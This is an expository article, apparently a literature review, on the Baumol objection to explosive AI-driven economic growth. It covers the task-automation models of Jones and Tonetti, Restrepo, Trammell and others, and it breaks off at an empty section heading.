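# Replies to the Baumol objection: how full automation and new goods could lift the limit on AI-driven growth

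## What the Baumol constraint is and what a reply must show

According to the Baumol objection, artificial intelligence (AI) could become extremely good at most kinds of work without making total output grow extremely fast. The objection is named after William Baumol, an American economist who in 1967 worked out what happens when some activities keep getting more productive and others barely do. Work and spending shift toward the activities that improve slowly, and growth in the whole economy falls toward their pace. This limit on total growth is the Baumol constraint, and the objection assumes that it also applies to growth driven by AI.

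The Baumol objection disputes a forecast of explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define as world output rising above 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Output is compared with its earlier peak so that a mere recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Growth of 30% a year is roughly ten times the normal pace. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in under three years at 30%.

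A country can use its output to build more factories, but not more workers. If AI systems and robots could do what workers do, it could build those instead, and use the extra output to build still more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently yield explosive growth once this substitution covers most or all tasks. After reviewing nine objections, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

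### Why a slow service becomes dearer

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a sector where productivity grows fast and one where it grows slowly. In the fast sector, labor is only a means to a product. People buying an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. In the slow sector, the labor is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of players' time to perform, and critics and audiences would dislike any attempt to reduce that. Baumol granted that the difference is one of degree (the jet airplane made traveling lecturers more productive), but thought it came from the nature of the activities rather than from accidents of history.

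Suppose that productivity and wages in the fast sector both rise 2% a year. The factory pays 2% more for an hour of work and gets 2% more goods from it, so the cost of each good stays the same. The quintet must also raise pay, or its players will eventually leave for better-paid work, but it gets no extra music in return. Its costs therefore rise 2% a year and double in 35 years.

The rise in wages makes the example easy to follow, but the result does not depend on it. Say that an hour of labor yields a units of the slow service, and b·e^(rt) units of the fast good, where r is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector and t is time. With the same hourly wage W in both sectors, the relative cost of the slow service is

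(W / a) ÷ (W / b·e^(rt)) = (b / a)·e^(rt)

The wage cancels out, and the ratio grows without limit at rate r. The ratio measures the goods given up for an hour of horn playing. When an hour in the factory makes twice as many goods, an hour on stage means giving up twice as many. The wage cancels only because labor is the sole input in both sectors, an assumption that matters a good deal once machines do the work in one of them.

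A higher price does not by itself mean more spending, since people may simply buy less. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, captures how they respond. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities bought shifts toward the cheaper good when the relative price changes by 1%. Suppose that concerts double in price relative to goods and σ is 0.5. People then cut their concertgoing, relative to goods, by about 29%, and still end up spending 41% more on concerts relative to goods than before. At σ = 1 the cutback exactly offsets the price rise. Economists call two goods complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, and only for complements does dearness push up the slow service's spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. (Rising incomes can push it up as well, if richer people want proportionately more services.)

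Baumol thought that only some activities with slow productivity growth would absorb a growing share of people's incomes. Higher education was doing so because families felt they could not do without a degree. Large and stately houses, which are expensive to run and easier to forgo, had virtually disappeared.

Coey (2025) gives the simplest extreme case, an economy that makes only houses and computer code, which people want in fixed proportions (σ = 0). At first, half the workers build houses and half write code. Productivity then rises without limit in coding but stays constant in building. Workers move from coding to building until nearly all of them are building houses. The output of houses and usable code approaches twice its initial level but can never exceed it, however productive coding becomes.

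### How the slow sector pulls down total growth

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all the goods in the economy, in which each good counts according to its current share of spending. As a formula, in the form that Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, uses for consumption:

g = Σ sᵢ·gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the spending share of good i and gᵢ is the growth rate of its quantity. If a good takes 20% of spending and its quantity rises 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. With a fast sector growing 30% a year, a slow sector growing 1%, and spending split evenly between them, the total is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1% = 15.5%. The table shows what happens as the slow sector's share goes up, and how fast the fast sector would have to grow to bring the total to 30% anyway. (The formula is exact only over short intervals, so for annual rates this large the figures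 are approximate.)

| Slow sector's share of spending | Total growth, with the fast sector at 30% and the slow at 1% | Fast-sector growth needed for a total of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5% | 59% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 291% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 2,901% |

The fast sector grows at 30% all the way down the middle column, but it adds less to total growth as its share of spending falls. This is also why people who expect explosive growth focus so much on the slow sector. When the slow sector has 90% of spending, doubling the fast sector's growth to 60% raises total growth only from 3.9% to 6.9%, while raising the slow sector's growth from 1% to 10% raises the total to 12%.

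Measured growth depends on how goods are weighted, so the constraint could look like an accounting artifact. In *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a note on the US national accounts, Jones (2002) imagines people who always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. The number of computers grows 10% a year and the number of oranges stays fixed. If goods are weighted by current spending, growth is 5% a year indefinitely. Until 1997, US statisticians valued all output at the prices of a fixed base year. Under that method, computers make up a growing share of total output and measured growth rises toward 10%, even though people care about oranges as much as before. The old method would have put actual US growth in 1998 at 6.6%, compared with a little under 4% under the new one.

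Current shares are the better weights because they reflect what people would now pay for a bit more of each thing. With these weights, though, growth can fall toward zero while people become far better off. Code drops out of the average in Coey's economy because it has become so abundant that its price has collapsed. If the two goods don't have to be used in fixed proportions, that abundance can still be worth a great deal. So someone can accept the Baumol constraint, which limits a growth rate, and still expect AI to transform daily life. But Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth in terms of output as statistical agencies measure it, so a defense of explosive growth in that sense has to succeed under the share-weighted formula.

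### The argument applied to AI

The standard statement of the objection is Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. It treats AI as the latest stage of about two centuries of automation, and it describes GDP as a combination of many goods or tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Machines perform the automated tasks, and people perform the rest. As machines accumulate, the things they make become cheap and their share of total spending falls, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

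One of their simulations shows how strong the effect can be. Every year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Yet automated goods level off at about a third of GDP, workers still earn about two-thirds of it, and growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding.

Aghion and colleagues also argue that the constraint could remain even if production no longer needed human labor. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face a ceiling from Carnot's theorem, which limits how much work an engine can extract from heat. If output needs both computation and energy, even a superintelligent AI performing every task could be held back by whatever physics makes hard to improve.

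Later work calls the essential slow tasks weak links. Total output cannot rise far unless their quantity rises too. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution among tasks well below 1, which means that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Computers are the historical example. A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. These figures come from Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of recent work by Charles Jones. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so by the share-weighted formula a 30% jump in the quantity of software adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth.

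The history of computers is good evidence that a fast-improving sector with a small share of the economy cannot speed up the rest. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do most work, because computers never came close to that. Jones leaves open the possibility of large gains in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". This requirement delays the gains but does not rule them out.

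Weak links can be tasks inside production or things that households buy for their own sake, and a reply that works for one kind may be useless for the other. A drug company with excellent AI chemists still has to run trials, but it does not care who or what runs them as long as the results are sound. Someone who goes to a live concert, however, may care very much who is on stage.

### What the constraint needs, and which replies deny it

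To hold growth down permanently, the constraint needs all of the following:

- Some activity stays slow, whatever happens to technology elsewhere.
- Buyers will not replace that activity with something else.
- Its cost relative to other things keeps rising, so that its share of spending keeps climbing.

The most direct reply is that nothing has to stay slow. Under full automation, machines can do every task that people do, including physical work and building more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Aghion and colleagues find the same if machines take over every task and machine productivity keeps improving across the board. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the last essential tasks can be automated, and about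 limits like that of the power plant, which would remain even if they were. A more modest reply is that people can keep doing the core of a service while machines take over the support work, which helps to the extent that the support work was what kept the service slow.

Other replies concern buyers, who might accept a machine version of a service. Baumol conceded that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with a spectacular rise in productivity. Coey adds that σ can change, since the more expensive a slowly improving service gets, the more an inventor can earn by finding a substitute. Alternatively, buyers might keep the service as it is and spend their growing incomes on automated goods that have become cheap or on products that do not exist yet. The hard case for all these replies is the human-only service, which buyers value because a person provides it, so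 a machine version is a different good. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on Korinek's other work, list childcare, sports and the arts, religious services, and human oversight of AI as candidates. New products can also attract spending without raising measured growth, because they enter the share-weighted average like everything else. Trammell shows that new goods which improve slowly can lower measured growth while making people better off.

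Siegler, in *Alloway's Antidote To Baumol's Cost Disease*, reports a suggestion by Tracy Alloway, co-host of the podcast *Odd Lots*, that if AI raises productivity in many sectors without raising pay there, the cost of human services need not rise and could even fall. This cannot happen in Baumol's own model, because the wage cancels out of the relative cost of the two goods. Once machines make the good whose productivity grows quickly, the relative cost of the human service is the wage bill for one unit of it divided by the machine cost of one unit of that good. This ratio stops rising if wages fall at least as quickly as the machine cost. A fall in wages alone is not enough, because machine-made goods will be getting cheaper too, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation.

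Those who make the remaining reply accept that all of this is true now but dispute how long it will last. The two sides may be closer than they sound. According to Conversable Economist, AI's effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two, anyway", which is compatible with explosive growth after that.

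## What happens to growth when the last tasks are automated

In growth models, an economy in which machines do 99% of the work behaves very differently from one in which they do all of it. As long as even one essential task needs people, that task limits total output. If machines can do that task too, output depends only on the number and quality of machines, and machines can build more machines.

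### What perfect machines add while some tasks still need people

Jones and Tonetti describe production as a fixed list of tasks, all of them necessary. Either a person or a machine can do any given task:

Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the numbers of machines and workers doing it, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the amounts that one machine and one worker can do. Firms use whichever does the task more cheaply. If a worker costs 100 times as much as a machine, automating a task saves money once a machine can do more than a hundredth of what a worker does.

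The tasks then combine into total output Y. Leaving out a term for general productivity, the formula is

Y = (Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where αᵢ is the importance of task i. With σ below 1, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero when its quantity becomes infinite. The other terms stay where they were, which is why output stays finite.

From this one can work out the most that automating a group of tasks could add. In a competitive economy, a task's share of total cost equals its term's share of the sum. Perfect machines for tasks with a combined cost share of s remove a fraction s of the sum and leave 1 − s. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it rises by a factor of

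(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labor, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously.

About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers. Suppose half of this pays for cognitive work, the kind that someone could do remotely on a computer. AI that was infinitely productive at all of this work would raise output by 19% (a factor of 1.5^0.43), about as much as six years of growth at 3%.

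The table gives the factor for other shares and elasticities. A later version of the paper uses σ = 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the paper.

| Cost share of the tasks that machines do perfectly | Output rises by a factor of, at σ = 0.2 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
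| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 5.6 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The choice of σ greatly changes the result in every row except the last, where it has no effect. The gains in the other rows happen only once. An economy that becomes 3.6 times as productive has gained the equivalent of about 43 years of growth at 3%, but afterward the speed of the people doing the remaining tasks still limits its growth.

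The formula understates the gains in one respect, because it holds the quantity of the remaining tasks fixed. Workers who lose their tasks to machines can move to the tasks that are left. Suppose that people start out doing every task and are equally good at all of them. If perfect machines take over 95% of the tasks, each remaining task can have twenty times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of 3.6 × 20, or 72. (Jones and Tonetti allow for this in their formula for labor productivity, where the exponent is 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ).) Some of that gain has already happened, since Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines do about 80% of tasks in US business today. Still, an economy could become many times richer while still subject to the Baumol constraint, but it could not keep growing quickly once the workers had finished moving.

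### A fixed remainder and a shrinking one

Suppose machines can never do 5% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. As machines accumulate in the other 95% of tasks, output eventually becomes proportional to the labor available for the remaining 5%. Income per person can then grow only as fast as people get better at those remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume people improve by 0.5% a year, which is partly a guess but fits their finding that people have improved very little at any given task since 1950.

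The outcome is less clear if there is always some task that machines cannot do, but the share of such tasks keeps falling toward zero. Workers then crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and each of those tasks has more people doing it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows at roughly

h + x/(1 − σ)

where h is now the rate at which people improve and x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In recent decades x has been around 2% in the US, which at σ = 0.3 contributes 2.9 percentage points of growth. To contribute 30 points, x would have to be 21%. Machines would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks about every three years, and keep doing so.

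Whether x can reach such levels depends on a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of this loop in a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

with x and total growth g measured at the start. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, even though some human task always remains.

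Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95 if machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business, and 2.06 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. With population growth of 1%, the lower value implies that growth will gradually rise to 19% a year. That number deserves little weight, because the formula is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to 1. The formula gives 9% at Φ = 0.90 and 32% at Φ = 0.97.

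*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks as long as automation advances fast enough. But growth can explode in Jones and Tonetti's model as well, so the two differ less than the contrast suggests. Even if people always have something essential to do, fast growth is permanently ruled out only if the share of such tasks stops shrinking or shrinks too slowly.

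### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, output no longer depends on labor. Twice as many machines can do twice as much of every task, so output doubles. While some tasks still need people, doubling the machines less than doubles output, because the workforce is fixed and the workers' tasks become scarcer relative to everything else. Economists write the fully automated case as Y = A·K, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is output per machine.

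In Coey's economy of houses and code, output stalled once nearly everyone was building houses. Robot builders might be as slow as human ones and never improve, but their number could keep growing.

Trammell works this out for a population of robots that can produce everything, including more robots. Suppose that each robot can build A robots a year, or other goods of the same value. The economy puts part of its output into new robots, and a fraction d of the existing robots wears out each year. The number of robots then grows at

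g = (saving rate) × A − d

and as long as A is constant, output grows at the same rate.

This formula does not guarantee fast growth. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration for the US, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, investment is 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output per unit of capital, A, is then 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3%, about the economy's current growth rate. For 30% growth with the same rates of saving and wear, A would have to be 1.75. A robot, together with its share of the mines, factories and power plants behind it, would have to produce its own value in about seven months. If the economy saved half of its output, 17 months would be enough. Early robots that are expensive to make could take longer than that, and full automation would then arrive without explosive growth.

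But better technology raises A, which raises the growth rate itself. Trammell thinks the rate could rise very far, because some intelligent animals, such as octopuses, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He treats this as a lower bound on what robots could eventually do, since a robot economy could divide the work among many specialized factories, while an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but it is weak evidence about growth rates. A newly hatched octopus is tiny and gets nearly all of its later bulk from food that is already in the sea, whereas robots would have to mine and refine their materials.

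Trammell also argues that if robots did everything 100 times as fast as people, they could fit a thousand years of discoveries and new products into ten. He concedes that some kinds of progress may have to happen one step at a time, however many robots are available. Higher output of everything also translates into equally high measured growth only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that richer people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions as poorer people. Otherwise, as people get richer, they might shift their spending toward things whose output robots increase slowly, or that exist in fixed supply.

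Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is largely right for tasks that machines can do. If one task lags, the economy can assign more machines to it, and the total number of machines keeps growing. But σ matters again if the machines depend on something they cannot produce. Bayesian Investor expects the main limits after 2030 to resemble limits on energy, also the example Aghion and colleagues gave. Unlike the supply of people, the supply of energy can grow as robots build more power plants, so energy would slow growth only to the extent that fuel, materials or suitable sites ran short, or that power plants took longer to build than everything else.

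### Work that growth needs and work it can do without

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), growth stays finite even after full automation. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to replicate any human work with a finite amount of computing. Some jobs may need a great deal of computing, and for physical work the term also covers energy and control over machinery. Computing power grows without limit, at a pace set outside the model.

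Restrepo divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work:** output can grow without limit only if the quantity of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science.
- **Supplementary work:** output can grow without limit while both the quantity of this work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. The examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

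Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose instead that some of it were done only by people. Because the number of people is fixed, the amount of this work could not keep growing, but total output would, since ever more computing power would be available for everything else. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of an extra unit of the human work would then rise without limit. But replicating that unit takes only a finite amount of computing, and computing does not become more valuable as it becomes more abundant. At some point, it therefore becomes worthwhile to move computing power into the bottleneck.

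Restrepo argues that people cannot remain the only ones doing bottleneck work once computing power vastly exceeds the human workforce, even if computers are least efficient at that work. The theory of comparative advantage might seem to imply that they should, because two trading partners gain when each does what it is relatively best at. But under such complete specialization, a small, fixed workforce would do an essential task alone, and the imbalance between that task and all the others would keep getting worse.

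If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate the whole workforce, and A is output per unit of computing. When Q equals H, a 30% rise in computing power raises output by 15%. When Q is nine times H, the same rise adds 27%. People contribute a fixed amount, as they do under the Baumol constraint, but here its share of output falls toward zero instead of rising toward 100%. Supplementary work that stays human also adds only a bounded amount, so its share vanishes as well.

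In the long run, output therefore grows at the same rate as computing power, or faster if science is also automated. If g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make, output with automated science grows at g_Q·(1 + 1/β). With β = 3, automating science makes growth a third faster. There is no singularity, in which growth would run off to infinity, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy. In Trammell's model, by contrast, robots are made from current output, so any increase in what each robot can produce also speeds up the production of robots.

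Growth can also be explosive without a singularity. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, or about 29% a year. An economy growing at that rate would be close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and automated science with β = 3 would raise its growth rate to 39%.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing like this. For conventional microprocessors, the annual improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They acknowledge that graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer, but think these face the same physical limits. Without cheaper chips or better algorithms, more computing power requires proportionally more spending. This is a serious problem if income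 grows slowly, but less so if machines already do all the work, because the output available for building chips then grows with the stock of machines.

Reaching that point could be difficult. Thompson and colleagues note that many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. If that cost falls too slowly, firms have little reason to buy the computing power that automation needs, and the economy could settle into a state where computing power stops growing. Restrepo's result would then never apply, even though AGI was technically possible. They also object that doubling labor and computing power can always double output in the model, which might not be true if production also needed rare earth minerals, for example.

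On another point, their commentary strengthens Restrepo's case. They doubt that any amount of computing could replace athletes, because much of what spectators pay for is the athletes' struggles and achievements. But they show that work only humans can do, such as sports, need not hold back growth. It is enough for machines to do some set of tasks whose expansion can raise output without limit, while the value of an extra unit of the remaining human work stays bounded.

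The condition about value matters most. If people would pay ever more for a human performance as they got richer, that performance would be bottleneck work by Restrepo's definition. He classifies live entertainment as probably supplementary, but this is a judgment about what people will want, which can't be confirmed from the model.

### The reward for automating a bottleneck

Restrepo's argument depends on the rising price of tasks that machines do not yet do. When σ is low, that price can rise very quickly. Suppose the quantity of one task stays fixed while the quantity of every other task doubles. At σ = 0.3, the price of the fixed task relative to the others rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, and spending on it relative to each of the others rises about fivefold. These increases are how a slow task reduces total growth, but they also make automating that task far more profitable.

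Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model this response for machines that learn from data. Performing a task generates data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work, so workers help to train their own replacements. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η, which is between 0 and 1, captures diminishing returns. With η = 0.2, doubling a machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data.

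Even if data from one task is useless for the others, the economy eventually becomes fully automated whenever σ ≤ 1/η. Since η is below 1, 1/η is above 1, so the condition always holds when tasks are complements (σ < 1), which is the case where the Baumol constraint applies.

If automation stopped while humans still did some tasks, machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, and labor would become ever more expensive relative to machine time, as Baumol's argument predicts. People would also keep generating data about their own tasks, which would improve the machines that could replace them. Eventually a machine would be cheaper than a person for the next task, and automation would resume.

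A version with two groups of tasks, a core that machines already do and a periphery that people do, shows how strong the effect is. Machines start doing the peripheral tasks once their productivity there passes a threshold proportional to the core's productivity raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. With σ = 0.5, this power is −1, so doubling the core's productivity halves the threshold. With σ = 0.3, doubling it cuts the threshold to about a fifth. For example, as machines get better at software, they can be less productive at plumbing and still be worth using there.

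If tasks are close substitutes, with σ above 1/η, automation can stall. Capital concentrates on the tasks that machines do best, which generates more data about those tasks, and some work can remain human permanently. This human work does not hold back total output, because people can replace the output of slow tasks with that of fast ones. Even when tasks are close substitutes, automation does not stall if data about any task helps machines with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

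Full automation can take a very long time. With a fixed stock of capital, Farboodi and colleagues find that the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. At η = 0.2 this is t^(−1/4), so t has to become sixteen times as large for the share to halve. If some output is instead used to build more machines, data and capital reinforce each other, and output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. Real output can't become infinite, so some limit outside the model would have to stop it. Farboodi and colleagues prove the result for tasks that are all equally easy to learn, a simplification they consider largely cosmetic. But it leaves out the differences between easy tasks and hard ones, which are central to the Baumol objection.

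Markets may also respond too weakly to a bottleneck. The data a firm generates can help every other firm, but in the model the firm earns nothing from this benefit. Farboodi and colleagues compare the market with a planner who takes the benefit into account, in a simplified economy with two groups of tasks and no labor. If σ is below 1/η, the planner at first puts more capital than the market does into the tasks with less data, accepting lower output during that time to relieve the bottleneck sooner.

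The high price of a bottleneck task can attract any amount of money and talent to automating it, but that won't help if no machine can do the task. Farboodi and colleagues assume that machines improve without limit at every task as data accumulates, and Restrepo assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing. Jones and Tonetti assume neither. They simulate one future in which 3% of tasks are never automated and another in which all tasks eventually are. Both simulations start from the same record of past automation, which is not enough to tell which future is coming.

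## Why AI might reach activities that earlier machines did not

People who expect machines to take over the last human tasks often argue that earlier machines were too narrow to do so. Looms and dishwashers each raised productivity in one activity, while productivity in teaching and nursing grew slowly because nobody had built a machine that could do much of the work. If this is right, Baumol mistook a lack of suitable machines for a feature of the services themselves. AI that could learn any mental work, together with robots that could do any physical work, would make automation possible in every sector at about the same time.

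The opposing view is that AI is one more round of automation, and that earlier rounds left growth about where it was.

### General across sectors or across tasks

Jones, in an essay finished before he joined the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, points out that past technology replaced many physical tasks but only a few narrow mental ones, which made human intelligence more valuable. Computers fit this pattern. Almost half the workforce used a keyboard at work by 1993, according to Quartz (2026), but information was only an input to decisions that trained experts still made. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, find that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations with more education and higher pay. Their model predicts that AI will do the reverse. If so, AI can do mental work that earlier machines left to people, though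 plenty of other work will remain, at least in the medium run.

AI can be narrow too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said we should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones says this is because they do more than read scans.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is widely adopted, leads to many other inventions and keeps improving (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*). The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, since nearly all work needs light, but it does not qualify because it stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The electric dynamo qualifies, partly because it let manufacturers reorganize their factories. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI also qualifies and that, like the microscope, it makes research more efficient.

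Being a general-purpose technology would not be enough for AI to lift the Baumol constraint. The steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet are also general-purpose technologies, and none of them brought explosive growth. Every sector found a use for them, but they did only some of the tasks within each sector. A hospital has electric light, elevators and computers, but nurses still turn patients by hand. To lift the constraint, machines have to be able to do nearly all the tasks in the hospital. A language model comes much closer to this than a dynamo does, because the same system can draft a discharge letter and plan the ward's shifts without anyone designing a separate machine for each.

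In the past, someone had to invent a machine for each new task to be automated, and often spend decades refining it. If most of the work of building an AI system carries over from one task to the next, machines could take over new tasks much faster than before.

Jones also presents the pessimistic case, in which engines, electricity and semiconductors only kept US growth from falling below its usual 2% a year, and AI will do the same for a while longer. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but doubt AI will automate the whole economy quickly, in part because many jobs are messy.

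There is also some evidence that sectors will not all improve at once. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe AI's impact as very uneven across the economy and expect it to become more so, because many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate for this reason. But a cheap model may do such tasks well enough, so low spending on frontier AI in a sector doesn't necessarily mean the sector will be slow to improve.

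### How much US growth came from automation

Both sides appeal to history, which Jones and Tonetti try to measure using total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that doesn't come from additional labor and capital. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

Jones and Tonetti first need to know which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical agency records this. They got estimates from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that uses a language model. For each sector, the model listed at least 100 essential tasks, which had to exist in 1950 and be something people could do. In car manufacturing, these include assembling engines, installing windshields and managing the factory. The model then estimated how much of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on. The average estimated share for private business rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in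 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

With x at this 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the crowding of workers into the remaining tasks adds x/(1 − σ), or 2.4% a year, to labor productivity. Jones and Tonetti measure growth of 2.3% after adjusting for changes in labor's share of income, which leaves about −0.1% for everything else, including people getting better at any given task. They find this plausible, since a college graduate today, working without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950 was.

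The calculation assumes that the tasks machines take over at any time use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complicated mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Since people barely improved, nearly all the productivity growth must have come from machines improving at the tasks they already did. Machines received 35% of income on average, so their improvement counts with that weight:

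1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The 3.6% is how much faster machines improved each year than people did. It is a lower bound, because the −0.1% is an upper bound.

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that automation stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they actually did, but they perform only the third of tasks that were already automated by then. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements hardly matter. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 disappears.

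A firm automates a task when a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain grows in later years as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti note that automation contributed nothing to growth if one counts only the savings at the moment of the switch. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half of growth.

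The 87% also depends on σ and on the language model's estimates:

| Assumption | Machines improved faster than people by at least (points a year) | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with automation half as fast as the model estimated | 0.1 | No figure reported |

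A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. For the last row, applying their method gives a rough loss of about 0.04 points of growth a year, which is the difference in capital's share (at most 0.42) times the 0.1 points. This is only a few percent of total growth. The true loss could be larger, but the method would no longer show that automation mattered much.

The result depends heavily on whether the language model estimated the pace of automation correctly. Overstating the share of tasks done by humans by the same proportion in every decade would not change the result, because the calculation uses only the rate at which that share declines. But if the model overstated the human share more in earlier decades, the estimated pace would be too fast. If machines already did 60% of tasks in 1950, for example, the pace falls from 1.7% to 1.0% a year. In their January 2026 draft,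 Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, which then showed essentially all growth disappearing. The 87% figure comes from their March draft and may not be final, because they released a newer version in November.

### A steady pace and steady growth

If the estimates are roughly right, they support the reply in one important way. People did two-thirds of tasks in 1950, and machines have since taken over about 70% of those. Much of the work that was slow then no longer is. Growth came mainly from automating more tasks, and better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little without that.

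The same estimates make it harder to argue that continued automation will bring explosive growth. Machines took over remaining human tasks at a fairly stable pace for seven decades, slightly slower since 2000, and growth did not speed up. Explosive growth would require AI to be general enough to take over remaining tasks at 21% a year, about twelve times the past pace.

Their own scenario for "A.I. as a break with the past" starts from a pace of about 4%, which they take from the computer industry. That is fast for an industry that built one kind of machine after another, but it is weak evidence about a system that can switch from one task to any other. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The historical record cannot settle that disagreement, because every past machine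 was narrow compared with AI of this kind.

### Services that became productive

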